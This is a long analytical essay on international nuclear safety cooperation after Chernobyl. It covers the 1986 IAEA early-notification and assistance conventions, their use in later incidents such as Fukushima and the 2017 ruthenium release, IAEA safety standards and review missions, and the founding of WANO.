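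Carol Kessler, who worked for the NRC and the State Department, remembered strong opposition in Washington as well, from military representatives. At one interagency meeting, an officer stood on a chair and told the others that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives by negotiating with the Soviets. This is one participant's recollection, and it does not include the officer's argument. But it shows that not everyone in the American government accepted that reactor safety could be separated from the military contest, even after the Soviet delegation had spoken so freely in Vienna.

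Reagan and Gorbachev broke the deadlock by jointly calling for an agreement on reactor safety at their December 1987 summit, where they also signed the treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, and his Soviet counterpart signed the resulting memorandum on 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident. It set up a joint committee and ten working groups, which covered safety regulation, plant operations, research and radiation protection. According to the NRC, similar agreements with other Soviet-bloc countries soon followed, and after 1989 the agency used them to help those countries set up their own regulators.

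### Three cases that went differently

Six factors could each explain why cooperation came when it did: fallout, Gorbachev's reforms, the wider thaw, the Soviet Union's reputation, the interests of the Western nuclear industry, and earlier drafts. Some of these had been present on earlier occasions without leading to cooperation.

The fallout from the 1957 Maiak explosion, often called the Kyshtym disaster, stayed almost entirely inside the Soviet Union. American intelligence had reports of an accident within a few years but kept them secret. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev made the accident public in the West in 1976. Moscow did not confirm it until 1989, three years after Gorbachev told the Politburo that keeping secrets about Chernobyl would harm the country.

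In the 1960s an IAEA draft for a general agreement on emergency help failed to become a treaty, but four Nordic countries concluded a regional agreement with the agency in 1963. The world still had few power reactors, and no accident had yet given governments much reason to hurry.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the IAEA hosted a review of what had gone wrong, and the United States proposed a treaty on information and cooperation. According to van Gorkom, Britain and others opposed it, and the agency's staff wrote non-binding guidelines instead. The reactor's containment had held in nearly all the radioactive material, so no other country had suffered fallout.

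| Case | Fallout traced in other countries | Type of plant | US–Soviet relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiak, 1957 | No | Military | Hostile | Official secrecy until 1989 |
| IAEA draft, 1960s | No accident behind it | None | Mixed | No general treaty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Civil | Worsening | Treaty proposal failed |
| Emergency conventions, 1986 | Yes | Civil | Improving but tense | Adopted in five months |
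| US–Soviet memorandum, 1988 | Yes, two years earlier | Civil | Good | Ten working groups |

### Which explanations survive

Fallout that other countries could trace is the most plausible necessary condition for the treaties. In 1979 there had been an accident, the United States was willing and there was a concrete proposal, but these were not enough to produce a treaty. Cold War hostility cannot have been the main obstacle, since one of the leading opponents was Britain, an American ally. Britain signed in 1986, after fallout had contaminated sheep on British farms. But only a very large accident sends that much fallout abroad, so comparing 1979 with 1986 cannot establish whether governments were responding to the fallout itself or to the size of the disaster.

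The records suggest that American policy was shaped by the arms talks and European opinion, and perhaps by concern about the future of nuclear power. Fallout does not explain it, since only one of the 25 milk samples that the Environmental Protection Agency analysed on 15 May 1986 contained radioactive iodine.

The treaties did not require a real thaw in relations. On 30 August, the day after the review meeting closed, the KGB arrested an American reporter, Nicholas Daniloff, on a charge of spying. His case was still unresolved when the governments adopted the conventions on 26 September, two weeks before the failed summit at Reykjavik. The bilateral exchanges followed political relations more closely. They stopped over Afghanistan, resumed with the 1985 summit and led to an agreement only when the two leaders wanted one. A multilateral body with its own staff and a deadline seems to have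 worked without much trust between the two powers, while their regulators could do little until political relations allowed it.

Concern for reputation is the best documented of Moscow's motives, and it explains why the Soviets were open about some things and silent about others. Gorbachev wanted openness about the accident because foreigners had already measured and modelled it, so a lie would only cause more embarrassment. The delegation kept quiet about the control rods, which nobody abroad had publicly suspected. The effect of this concern therefore depended partly on the fallout, since it pushed the leadership towards honesty only where others could check.

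Maiak complicates this, since by 1986 foreigners broadly knew about that accident too. Moscow may have kept silent because the plant was military, or because no foreign government had contaminated milk to complain about, and one case is not enough to tell which. Gorbachev's rule in July makes the military explanation more likely. It also suggests that Soviet leaders had to believe, before cooperating, that they could open the reactor files without opening the weapons files. They managed this even though the same ministry was responsible for both.

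The interests of the Western nuclear industry explain only part of the cooperation. American utilities had at least as much reason to want reassuring international rules in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, but no treaty followed. The industry's influence is easier to see in September 1986, when, in van Gorkom's view, operators, builders and regulators united against binding safety rules. The earlier drafts and guidelines mattered mainly because they let the group in Vienna finish in three weeks. Without them it would have needed years, and by then the political will would probably have gone.

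Gorbachev's part is the hardest to isolate, because the accident itself strengthened the case for reform, and he later called it a historic turning point. His commitment to reform did not prevent the first weeks of silence, and the American embassy thought the accident had strained even the limited Soviet idea of openness. If the reactor had exploded in the spring of 1984, under the ailing Konstantin Chernenko and with arms talks suspended, the Swedes would still have detected the radioactive cloud and probably traced it just as fast. Moscow would have had to admit the accident, but it might never have sent anyone to Vienna to explain it.

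## The 1986 conventions on early notification and assistance

Governments adopted two treaties in Vienna in September 1986. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must warn others when an accident for which it is responsible may affect them. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a state can ask for help and on what terms others give it. Both treaties apply only after an accident or emergency has occurred, and they don't interfere with how a government runs its reactors.

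### Five months from accident to treaty

The drafters could draw on earlier agreements and guidelines. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces this work back to 1959, when the IAEA first planned how to arrange help after a radiation accident. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and from 1977 several European states signed agreements with each other on warnings and mutual aid. Non-binding guidelines followed in INFCIRC/310 (1984), which covered emergency help, and INFCIRC/321 (1985), which covered which accidents to report and what information to exchange when radioactive material crosses a border. The agency's staff prepared a working draft of each treaty, and government experts began discussing the drafts on 21 July 1986. By mid-August, experts from 62 countries had agreed on both texts.

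A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the treaties on 26 September. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. According to the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the first day, so it came into force on 27 October. Twelve governments, including those of the Soviet Union, Britain, China and both German states, promised to apply it provisionally. Boris Shcherbina, who had chaired the Soviet inquiry into the accident, signed for the Soviet Union. The assistance convention came into force in February 1987.

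### Who must warn whom, and when

A state must warn others of an accident only if three conditions hold. The accident must involve one of the facilities or activities listed in Article 1. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

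Berthold Moser points out in the joint volume of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency that a release of radioactive material must be at least probable to trigger the duty to notify, but it need only be possible that the release will cross a border. A government can therefore owe a warning before anything has escaped, for example when a core is melting but the containment still holds.

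The treaty gives no figure for "radiological safety significance" and does not name anyone to judge it. In practice, the government that had the accident decides first, because it knows the most. Norbert Pelzer, another lawyer writing in the same volume, considers this the treaty's main weakness. He argues that even if the treaty had been in force in April 1986, the Soviet Union would probably not have reported Chernobyl, and that its silence would have been lawful because it maintained that nothing harmful had reached other countries.

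Had the notification convention been in force, Moscow might well have kept silent, but Pelzer goes too far in calling that silence lawful. Article 1 applies if the release could matter to another state, and a government can't settle that question by denying it. Soviet leaders knew by 29 April that the cloud was spreading, so continued silence would have been a breach, but no other state could have forced a ruling on it.

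Under Article 11, if two states cannot settle a dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out, and the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did so when they signed. Britain was the only recognized nuclear-weapon state that signed without opting out. The Soviet declaration, reproduced in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, required all parties to agree in each individual case before a dispute went to arbitration or the Court. Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics that signed in their own names, used the same wording, and most of Moscow's allies made similar reservations. The American declaration, a single sentence, had much the same effect. Both superpowers therefore accepted a duty to warn their neighbours, but no court could rule, without their consent, on whether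 they had met it.

Italy wanted to remove the threshold and declared that states should report every accident, even one with no effects abroad. Compliance with such a rule would have been easier to check, but the rule would also have produced many reports of no use to other states, and fewer states would probably have signed. Any alert system with a severity threshold, including one for AI, has to specify who decides whether an incident meets it.

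Once the duty applies, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what has happened, when and where. It can tell those countries directly or through the agency. It must then "promptly" supply whatever it knows of the following:

- the facility involved and the cause of the accident;
- the amount and form of the material released, and the height it reached;
- the weather and the results of radiation monitoring;
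- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- how the release is likely to develop.

The notifying state has to keep the information it sends up to date and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected states promptly. Recipients can use the information freely unless the sender gives it in confidence. Had the convention been in force and followed in 1986, Sweden would have received in one message most of what it had to work out from air filters and weather maps. However, the treaty sets no deadline in hours, and a government cannot pass on what it has not yet found out.

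The IAEA mainly passes on information. It must immediately forward a notification to the treaty's parties, its own members and any other country at risk, and it sends the detailed information to those that ask. It cannot demand a notification or inspect a plant where it suspects an accident. Each party names a contact point that is available around the clock. A party that has no nuclear activities of its own, but borders a country with a nuclear programme that has not joined the treaty, can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system.

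### Military reactors and nuclear weapons

The notification convention excludes weapons by listing the kinds of facility and activity it covers and leaving warheads and tests off the list. It does not mention weapons or armed forces.

| Source of the accident | Covered by Article 1? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor in a power station | Yes | The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located" |
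| Reactor in a submarine or satellite | Yes | Same wording |
| Military reactor for making plutonium | Yes | Same wording |
| Military reprocessing plant | Probably | The list includes any "nuclear fuel cycle facility", with no restriction to civil use |
| Radioactive source in a hospital or factory | Yes | The list includes medical, industrial and research isotopes |
| Isotope power source in a missile | Probably not | The list includes isotope power only in "space objects" |
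| Warhead in storage or transport | No | A warhead is neither fuel nor waste |
| Nuclear weapons test | No | Not on the list |

Article 3 allows states to report any other accident voluntarily. This includes accidents involving nuclear weapons or tests, and civil accidents whose effects are too small or too local to require a warning.

Lawyers disagree about what this means for military facilities. Moser considers facilities of the listed types covered, whether their use of nuclear energy is civil or military. Three IAEA lawyers, Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall, instead base the coverage on an obligation to report all accidents, which the five nuclear-weapon states accepted. In their chapter, they write that this obligation "implicitly includes military nuclear facilities".

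The wording of Article 1 supports Moser. It covers any reactor, and where the drafters wanted to limit an item to certain purposes, as with isotopes, they said so. The promise by the five states therefore matters only for what is missing from the list, chiefly weapons and tests. The British government seems to have understood it this way. In its declaration, it promised to give warning of an accident at "military facilities or equipment" that were "not of the type specified in article 1" but could have the same effects abroad. It thus defined the gap by type of equipment and did not suggest that all military facilities fell outside the treaty.

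On paper, then, the Soviet Union accepted a duty to report a future accident at the reactors of its Maiak weapons plant if the fallout could seriously affect other countries. This went further than the rule Gorbachev set in July, which had left military matters secret.

When India signed on 29 September, its representative expressed disappointment that the treaty did not cover accidents "from whatever source", including weapons and weapons tests, because the effects across borders would be equally damaging. The point about radiation is hard to dispute. Moser also regrets the omission, and explains that the states with nuclear weapons were not prepared to let international rules apply to their arsenals. India signed anyway, relying on what it called a "solemn assurance" by the five nuclear-weapon states that they would report all accidents. It said its policy was to give such public declarations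 the same weight as other international commitments.

It is doubtful whether these promises are legally binding. Under international law, a state can bind itself by a public statement. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But the state has to intend to be bound, and the wording in 1986 was cautious. Britain affirmed that it "would in practice notify". China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) promised to report "on a voluntary basis" other accidents that might have radiological effects across borders. Each government would also be the first to judge whether its promise covered an accident.

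### Asking for help

The assistance convention commits governments to even less. A state that needs help can ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organization, even if the accident happened elsewhere. It should specify the kind of help it needs, and the state it asks must promptly decide whether it can provide that help and tell the requesting state.

A state asked for help does not have to provide it. The IAEA's working draft would have required the state to use its "best endeavours" to help. Hans Blix told the drafters that this was a real obligation, though one that "does not go very far". Governments still removed it. Pelzer remarks that states could have reached the same result without a treaty.

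The assistance convention supplies ready-made terms, so that governments do not have to negotiate them during an emergency. The state receiving help directs the work on its own territory, unless the two sides agree otherwise. It must protect foreign teams, exempt them from taxes and not arrest them for anything they do as part of the work. It cannot seize their equipment and must decontaminate any that becomes radioactive. States along the route should make it easier for teams and equipment to pass through.

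According to Moser, the basic principle is that help is free unless the two sides agree on payment. They are supposed to consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear plants. The United States declared that it would instead expect reimbursement unless it said otherwise.

The liability terms protect the state that helps. If its team injures someone or damages property, the state that asked for help cannot sue and must deal with claims from third parties. This protection does not cover individuals who cause harm intentionally. Without it, a government that lent a crane or a medical team could owe far more than its help was worth.

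Several governments were unwilling to give up the right to sue. France and Ireland opted out of the rule on claims, and China would not apply it in cases of gross negligence. The United States reserved the right to treat each of these states as that state treated others. A government that took help from several countries could therefore owe each a different protection.

The treaty does not define a "radiological emergency". Moser thinks the term could include damage from nuclear weapons, even in war, although the IAEA's role is limited to peaceful uses. That reading would let a state ask for help after a weapons accident that no one had been obliged to report. Moser wanted an amendment to settle the matter.

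### Goiânia and Fukushima

The first serious test of the conventions came in September 1987, when two scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and broke open its caesium source. The powder inside glowed blue, and people shared it with family and friends. The authorities learned of the accident about two weeks later, after a physicist measured the radiation. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

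Article 1 of the notification convention covers medical sources, but the caesium released in the 1987 Goiânia accident stayed in Brazil, so Brazil did not have to warn other countries. Brazil had signed both conventions but not yet ratified them. It still asked the IAEA for help within days of discovering the accident, and foreign specialists came. The harmful delay occurred before any government knew of the accident, when a notification treaty could not have helped.

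The Fukushima accident in Japan clearly called for a warning. Within about six hours of the earthquake on 11 March 2011, and before the first large radioactive release, the Japanese authorities had told the IAEA that the Fukushima Daiichi plant was on heightened alert. Japan continued to send reports in the following days, so it met the basic duty to notify quickly.

Other governments complained mainly that Japan's reports lacked detail. Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who then headed the IAEA, publicly asked his country for better communication and flew to Tokyo within a week of the accident. The convention requires a state to share only the information it has, and much of the plant's instrumentation had lost power. The convention also did not make the agency responsible for assessing the information it received, a role governments added only later in 2011.

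A second complaint was about water released into the sea. On 4 April the plant's owner began releasing more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water to make room for much more radioactive water. South Korea protested that it had not been consulted. Japan considered the amount too small to matter abroad. It may well have been right, but it was judging the significance of its own release.

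### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, several countries told the IAEA that their air samplers were picking up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. The agency collected readings through its online emergency system and shared them with governments on 13 October in a document that later leaked, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The highest of about 400 readings, 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre, came from Romania on 30 September.

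France's nuclear regulator, ASN, ruled out a reactor accident in *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* because the ruthenium had arrived without any other artificial radioactive substance. It probably came from reprocessing spent fuel or manufacturing radioactive sources. German experts traced the air back and thought the southern Urals were the most probable origin, although they could not exclude other parts of southern Russia. Maiak (also spelled Mayak), which reprocesses spent fuel, is in the southern Urals.

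No country admitted to the release. On 20 November the Russian weather service reported that a station near Maiak had measured ruthenium at 986 times the usual level. The next day Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, denied any incident at its plants, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). In December a senior official at Maiak acknowledged that the ruthenium could have come from there, according to the environmental group Bellona (2017), but Rosatom continued to deny it.

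Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* argues that ruthenium levels were very high in Romania and Slovakia, some 3,000 kilometres from Maiak, and that the ruthenium appeared in Western Europe and the Urals at the same time. This defence is unconvincing because a cloud can stay concentrated over long distances, and high readings in Romania do not explain the deposits near Maiak.

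A Russian institute then set up an international commission, which failed to agree. In July 2018 ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted this and stood by its own analysis of where the release had probably occurred. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok et al., 2020) reports that stable ruthenium isotopes caught on air filters were consistent with civilian nuclear activity. The release therefore probably did not come from weapons work, so Russia could not easily have relied on the gap for weapons.

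It is less clear whether Russia broke the treaty. The French regulator wrote that the country responsible was required to inform the IAEA. The treaty covers reprocessing plants, and the material certainly crossed borders. But the same regulator found no risk to people in France, and Rosatom put the possible dose at 20,000 times below the permitted annual limit. If the release posed no health risk abroad, it may have fallen below the treaty's threshold for notification.

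The better argument for a duty to notify is that the treaty covers a release that "could be" significant. An operator who had just released that much ruthenium could hardly have been certain where it would go or how much would fall in one place. Russia denied that there had been an accident, rather than arguing that the release was too small to report.

The denial may have held because other countries had much less reason to press Moscow for an answer than they did in 1986. They again detected the cloud and roughly traced it, but this time it had not contaminated their milk or sheep.

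### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed five Rosatom employees at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The defence ministry first said that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded, that two people had died and that nothing harmful had escaped. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice reporting a brief rise in radiation, then took it down. Two days after the explosion Rosatom acknowledged the five deaths and said that the test had involved an "isotope power source".

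An American diplomat gave a different account at the United Nations in October. He said a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The Russian weather service had found short-lived isotopes nearby, which were more consistent with a reactor than with an isotope source.

The difference matters under the treaty because a reactor in a missile is still a reactor "wherever located", whereas an isotope power source in a missile is probably not covered. In either case, Russia owed a warning only if the release could have been significant for another country, and nobody has shown that it was. Radiation in Severodvinsk peaked at up to 16 times the normal level and fell within hours. Russia does not appear to have made a public notification under either article, and it was probably not legally required to. The promises of 1986 would not clearly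 have required one either, since the British and Chinese versions depended on possible effects abroad.

Within days, several Russian stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that sending the data was voluntary. The Swedes had identified the Chernobyl accident using samplers in Sweden that Moscow could not switch off.

### Membership and use in 2025 and 2026

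The notification convention has 136 parties, up from 97 in late 2005. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, they include four international organizations and 31 countries with operating nuclear power plants. All states with nuclear weapons are listed as parties except North Korea, which signed in 1986 and promised to apply the treaty provisionally.

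Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined both treaties in 2025. The Dutch government's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records that Uzbekistan opted out of binding dispute settlement under the notification convention. The Soviet Union had done the same in 1986. The recent changes listed in the Dutch record concern parties and their reservations, not the treaty's text.

Governments and the IAEA have mostly improved how the conventions work in practice. The agency runs an emergency centre around the clock and keeps a register of national teams that can assist. It simulated a serious accident at the Cernavodă plant in Romania in 2005 and ran another large exercise there in June 2025. The national authorities that send and receive warnings meet regularly, and the IAEA says these meetings are meant to improve implementation of the two conventions.

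The IAEA has also extended its procedures to deliberate acts. The treaties refer to accidents and emergencies, but since 2004 its manual for applying them has recognized that an emergency can begin with an attack. In June 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran told the IAEA that radiation outside the sites had not risen. Iran was therefore probably not obliged to warn its neighbours, but they still needed to know that there was no radioactive cloud.

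## IAEA safety standards and expert missions

The two conventions of 1986 deal with accidents that have already happened. To prevent accidents, governments relied mainly on the IAEA's safety standards, which most countries have no legal duty to follow, and on teams of experts who come only when a government invites them. Both have had more influence than their weak legal status suggests.

### From inspections to invitations

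Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to apply its safety standards to its own operations and to projects that use material, equipment or information it has supplied. The standards apply to a country's other nuclear activities only if its government asks.

The agency at first planned to enforce the standards on the projects it assisted. Rules approved in 1960 let it demand safety reports and, in some circumstances, send inspectors. According to Washington, in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, it never sent one uninvited. It worried about being blamed for an accident at a plant it had checked, and it had little leverage once it had delivered its help. The 1976 revision of the rules replaced the word "inspections" with "safety missions". By then, in contrast, the agency's safeguards inspectors were visiting plants under the Non-Proliferation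 Treaty.

In 1974 the IAEA began a programme of standards for nuclear power plants. By the time of the Chernobyl accident it had produced five codes of practice, on government organization, siting, design, operation and quality assurance, and 55 guides that went into more detail. These helped countries that were just starting with nuclear power much more than they helped experienced countries, which had their own rules.

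A week after governments adopted the two conventions, safety officials held a closed meeting in Vienna. *IAEA General Conference* (Hayne, 1986), a note for the British atomic energy authority, records that the chairman hoped to make the codes "legally binding". Sweden wanted binding numerical limits as well. Several other countries strongly resisted, saying that the codes were a minimum that governments had been able to agree on because it embarrassed nobody.

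Critics cited by Washington feared that binding standards would set a low international minimum and undermine strict national regulators. Committees do tend to write rules that way, but this is a weak argument against making the standards binding, since a country can always keep stricter rules of its own. The critics' better argument was that many old plants could not meet new design rules at a reasonable cost, although careful operation could make up for some of the defects. In 1988 the IAEA updated its codes and added a set of basic safety principles, but they remained recommendations.

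### How a recommendation becomes law

The standards now have three levels. The agency's staff draft them with outside specialists, committees of national experts review the drafts, and governments can comment. A Commission on Safety Standards, made up of senior national officials, then endorses the text. According to the joint volume of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency, the two upper levels also need the approval of the Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency between its annual conferences. The table shows what each level contains on the independence of the national regulator.

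| Level | Final approval | On the regulator's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Fundamentals | Board of Governors | Governments must maintain a legal framework for safety that includes an independent regulator |
| Safety Requirements | Board of Governors | The regulator must be free to decide on safety, and separate from bodies whose interests could sway it |
| Safety Guides | Director General | Advice on how to organize, staff and manage the regulator |

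The Requirements use "shall" and the Guides use "should", but even "shall" binds a government only if something else makes it binding. An agreement for IAEA assistance makes the standards binding for the project it covers. Otherwise, a state "can apply" them through its own regulations, according to the foreword to the Fundamentals (IAEA, 2006). Many states have done so, partly because it is easier than writing rules from scratch and partly because their own regulators helped draft the standards.

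The European Union has gone furthest. A 2009 directive requires its members to keep their nuclear regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and to invite an international review of their regulatory system at least every ten years. The IAEA usually provides the review, so hosting a visit that the agency offers as a service is close to a legal duty for EU countries.

### A regulator that can refuse

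Japan's case shows that a regulator's independence can matter a great deal and that a polite recommendation can achieve little. In 2007 the IAEA reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which sends regulators from several countries to assess another country's system. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which was a serious conflict of interest. The team mildly suggested that Japanese law should show the regulator's independence more clearly. Japan did not separate the regulator from the ministry until after the Fukushima accident.

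The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan created in 2012, had more freedom to refuse plant operators. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The regulator could therefore deny a company the use of an expensive plant without proof that a fault was active. An IAEA team reviewed the authority again early in 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

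Regulators in many other countries are still not independent enough. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) again lists regulators' independence among the things that review teams say need strengthening. The agency has a similar conflict of interest because it promotes nuclear energy as well as safety, and it kept both jobs in one department until about 1996.

### Three weeks at a plant

An Operational Safety Review Team, or OSART, looks at how people run a plant much more than at how engineers designed it. The IAEA started these missions in 1982 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island. The agency's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes the procedure.

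A government asks 18 to 24 months ahead for a mission to a particular plant. About a year before the visit, agency staff spend a few days at the plant agreeing on what the team will cover. The plant then assesses itself and sends the team documents. Two agency staff lead the mission. They are joined by up to 16 outside reviewers, mostly from plants and regulators in other countries.

The mission lasts about three weeks. The reviewers read documents and interview staff, but they generally spend more than half of their time watching people work. Each reviewer has a counterpart at the plant, who can point out when something the reviewer saw was unusual or when a translated document is misleading. The team meets daily to compare notes and agrees on its findings in the last week. A "recommendation" means that the plant should improve something to meet the IAEA standards. A "suggestion" is a chance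 to do better, and a "good practice" is something for other plants to copy.

An IAEA expert team cannot order a repair or shut down a reactor. Washington reports that teams have occasionally advised that it would be imprudent to keep a reactor running without improvements, but the decision stayed with the government. For 90 days, the final report goes only to the agency, the plant's owner and the regulator. The restriction then ends unless the host country objects. About 18 months after the mission, three to five reviewers return for a week to see what the plant has done in response.

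The findings are often ordinary. A team that visited the Shin Kori 2 reactor in South Korea in 2026 recommended improving industrial safety arrangements and contamination control, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). The team also praised a virtual system in which field workers and control-room operators train together. The first OSART went to the neighbouring Kori plant in August 1983.

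Chernobyl made the missions much more popular. The agency had carried out 13 by the autumn of 1986, then carried out ten in 1987 alone and at least one a month for a time after that. In its 2025 review, the IAEA counted 227 missions and 167 follow-up visits, and several more have taken place since.

### Incident reports and safety culture

The agency also runs an incident reporting system, which began in April 1983 and works with a similar one at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. National authorities report events at their plants so that others can learn from them. The 1975 accident near Leningrad, which the staff at Chernobyl never properly heard about, was the kind of event such a system is meant to cover. But the system depends on governments being willing to report, and Moscow did not acknowledge the control-rod flaw, found in 1983, until 1987.

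Even honest reports can have limited value for other plants. Hayne noted that at the Vienna meeting in October 1986, a French official argued that data from France's standardized reactors were really useful only for the individual plant. Most of those present agreed that an international system would mainly yield broad, general lessons. In 2024 the system received 65 reports, about one for every six of the 415 power reactors in operation. It is hard to know whether that reflects few incidents or reluctance to report.

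After Chernobyl, the IAEA added teams to analyse events in depth. According to a leaflet attached to Hayne's note, investigations too often stopped once they had identified the part or person that had failed. The new teams were to ask why nobody had noticed the weakness earlier. The Soviet account of August 1986 had stopped too early in this way, blaming the operators and leaving out the control rods.

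This way of thinking became part of "safety culture", which INSAG defined in 1991, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes that lead an organization and its staff to make safety their top priority and give it the attention it deserves. In practice this means asking, for example, whether workers report their own mistakes and whether managers will accept a delay for the sake of safety. The idea spread quickly through the agency's work. By the mid-1990s the agency had a separate service to help plants assess their safety culture, and OSARTs now cover the subject under leadership. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Adopts New Facility Safety Standards* (2016) reported that the Board of Governors had adopted standards that year that stressed the role of senior managers. Hospitals that use radiation have also taken up the idea.

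Rivals could easily share advice on safety culture, because explaining how to run a shift reveals nothing about weapons and very little about a company's designs. Safety culture is also a vague concept. Reviewers can count overdue repairs but have to infer attitudes from interviews, and after an accident almost any failure can look like a sign of bad culture.

### Do the missions reach the worst plants?

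A government decides whether to invite an OSART and which plant it reviews, so the plants that most need a review may never get one. Jack Barkenbus, a critic cited by Washington, suspected that states wanted favorable reviews more than advice.

Some of the evidence supports this. In October 1986 an agency official complained that nobody had offered certain types of reactor, including fast breeders, for review. The IAEA's table of missions lists no mission to Lithuania, home of the Ignalina RBMK plant, before 1995, by which time the country was independent. India, with more than twenty reactors, had hosted a single mission by May 2022.

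But the same table rules out the strongest version of the objection. By May 2022 every IAEA member with a working nuclear power plant had hosted at least one mission. Western governments worried most about Soviet-designed reactors, and the eight countries that relied mainly on them (Armenia, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine) had hosted 57 of the 213 missions, over a quarter. All 57 took place after Chernobyl, in 1988 or later.

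Washington replies to the objection that publicity puts pressure on plants to accept reviews. The agency has kept a database of findings since 1991, and as more plants accept reviews, the others find it harder to justify refusing. She concedes that a badly run plant might respond to the publicity by not inviting a team. The totals by country don't show whether this happens, because a government can offer its best plant for review and keep the team away from its worst.

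The agency reports that in 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, reviewers found that plants had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 97% of the issues raised by earlier missions. This answers Barkenbus's complaint that states ignored the advice, at least for plants that had a follow-up. Follow-ups became a standard part of the programme in 1989. The figure is weaker evidence that the missions prevent accidents, because "satisfactory progress" includes unfinished work, the agency was judging its own programme, and any problems the first team missed are not counted.

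### After Fukushima

Governments had another chance to make the missions compulsory after the Fukushima accident. In June 2011 Amano proposed random checks that would cover about one reactor in ten over three years. Governments did not accept this, and the action plan they adopted that September instead asked every country with nuclear plants to voluntarily host an OSART mission within three years.

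According to the IAEA, countries requested missions more often after the Fukushima accident. But its table lists none between the accident and May 2022 in Argentina, Belgium, Germany, South Korea, Sweden or Ukraine, all of which had reactors running. These countries may have felt they had enough reviews already, since plant operators also review each other and the EU ran stress tests after the accident. Still, all six ignored a request that their own governments had endorsed, and they faced no consequences.

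The written standards changed more reliably. In 2015 the Board approved revisions to five sets of Requirements. The revisions gave more weight to extreme natural hazards and to accidents affecting several reactors at one site. The agency published eight more guides in 2024 and is preparing a new long-term plan for the standards. Much of the current work concerns small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections, and designs not cooled by water. The existing standards mostly assume large water-cooled plants.

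Experts from rival countries continue to serve on the same teams. Chinese and American experts reviewed Shin Kori 2 together, and Russian, American and British regulators took part in a 12-day review of China's regulatory system, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. The standards have also been applied in an open dispute. When Japan began releasing treated water from Fukushima into the sea in 2023, China banned Japanese seafood. Experts from China, South Korea, Russia and the United States have since joined IAEA staff to review the releases, and their team found no breach of the standards, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. China's government did not accept that such findings settled the matter.

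## The World Association of Nuclear Operators and its peer reviews

The companies and ministries that run nuclear power plants also review each other's plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in Moscow on 15 May 1989. These reviews don't require a government's invitation. Governments don't belong to WANO, and it shares its report on a plant only within the industry.

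### The founding in Moscow

WANO's first chairman was Lord Marshall of Goring, a physicist who headed the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that supplied England and Wales. The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1991) summarizes his September 1990 speech to the agency's General Conference about how the association began. He said American power companies decided soon after Chernobyl that the world needed a body like the one they had set up at home after Three Mile Island. Électricité de France and other European companies agreed, and Soviet operators accepted the idea at a meeting in Paris in October 1987. Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister for nuclear power, hosted the founding meeting with Marshall.

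Accounts differ on who attended the signing of WANO's charter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reports that 150 organizations from 31 countries gathered to sign it. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reports the organizers' claim that nearly all of the 150 came. WANO now says that the leaders of every commercial reactor in the world took part. Marshall used the phrase "virtually all" in 1990, which supports the organizers' more cautious claim. The 31 countries probably included some that were still building their first plant, since fewer than 30 were generating nuclear power at the time. China and Romania, which were also still building theirs, had not yet joined.

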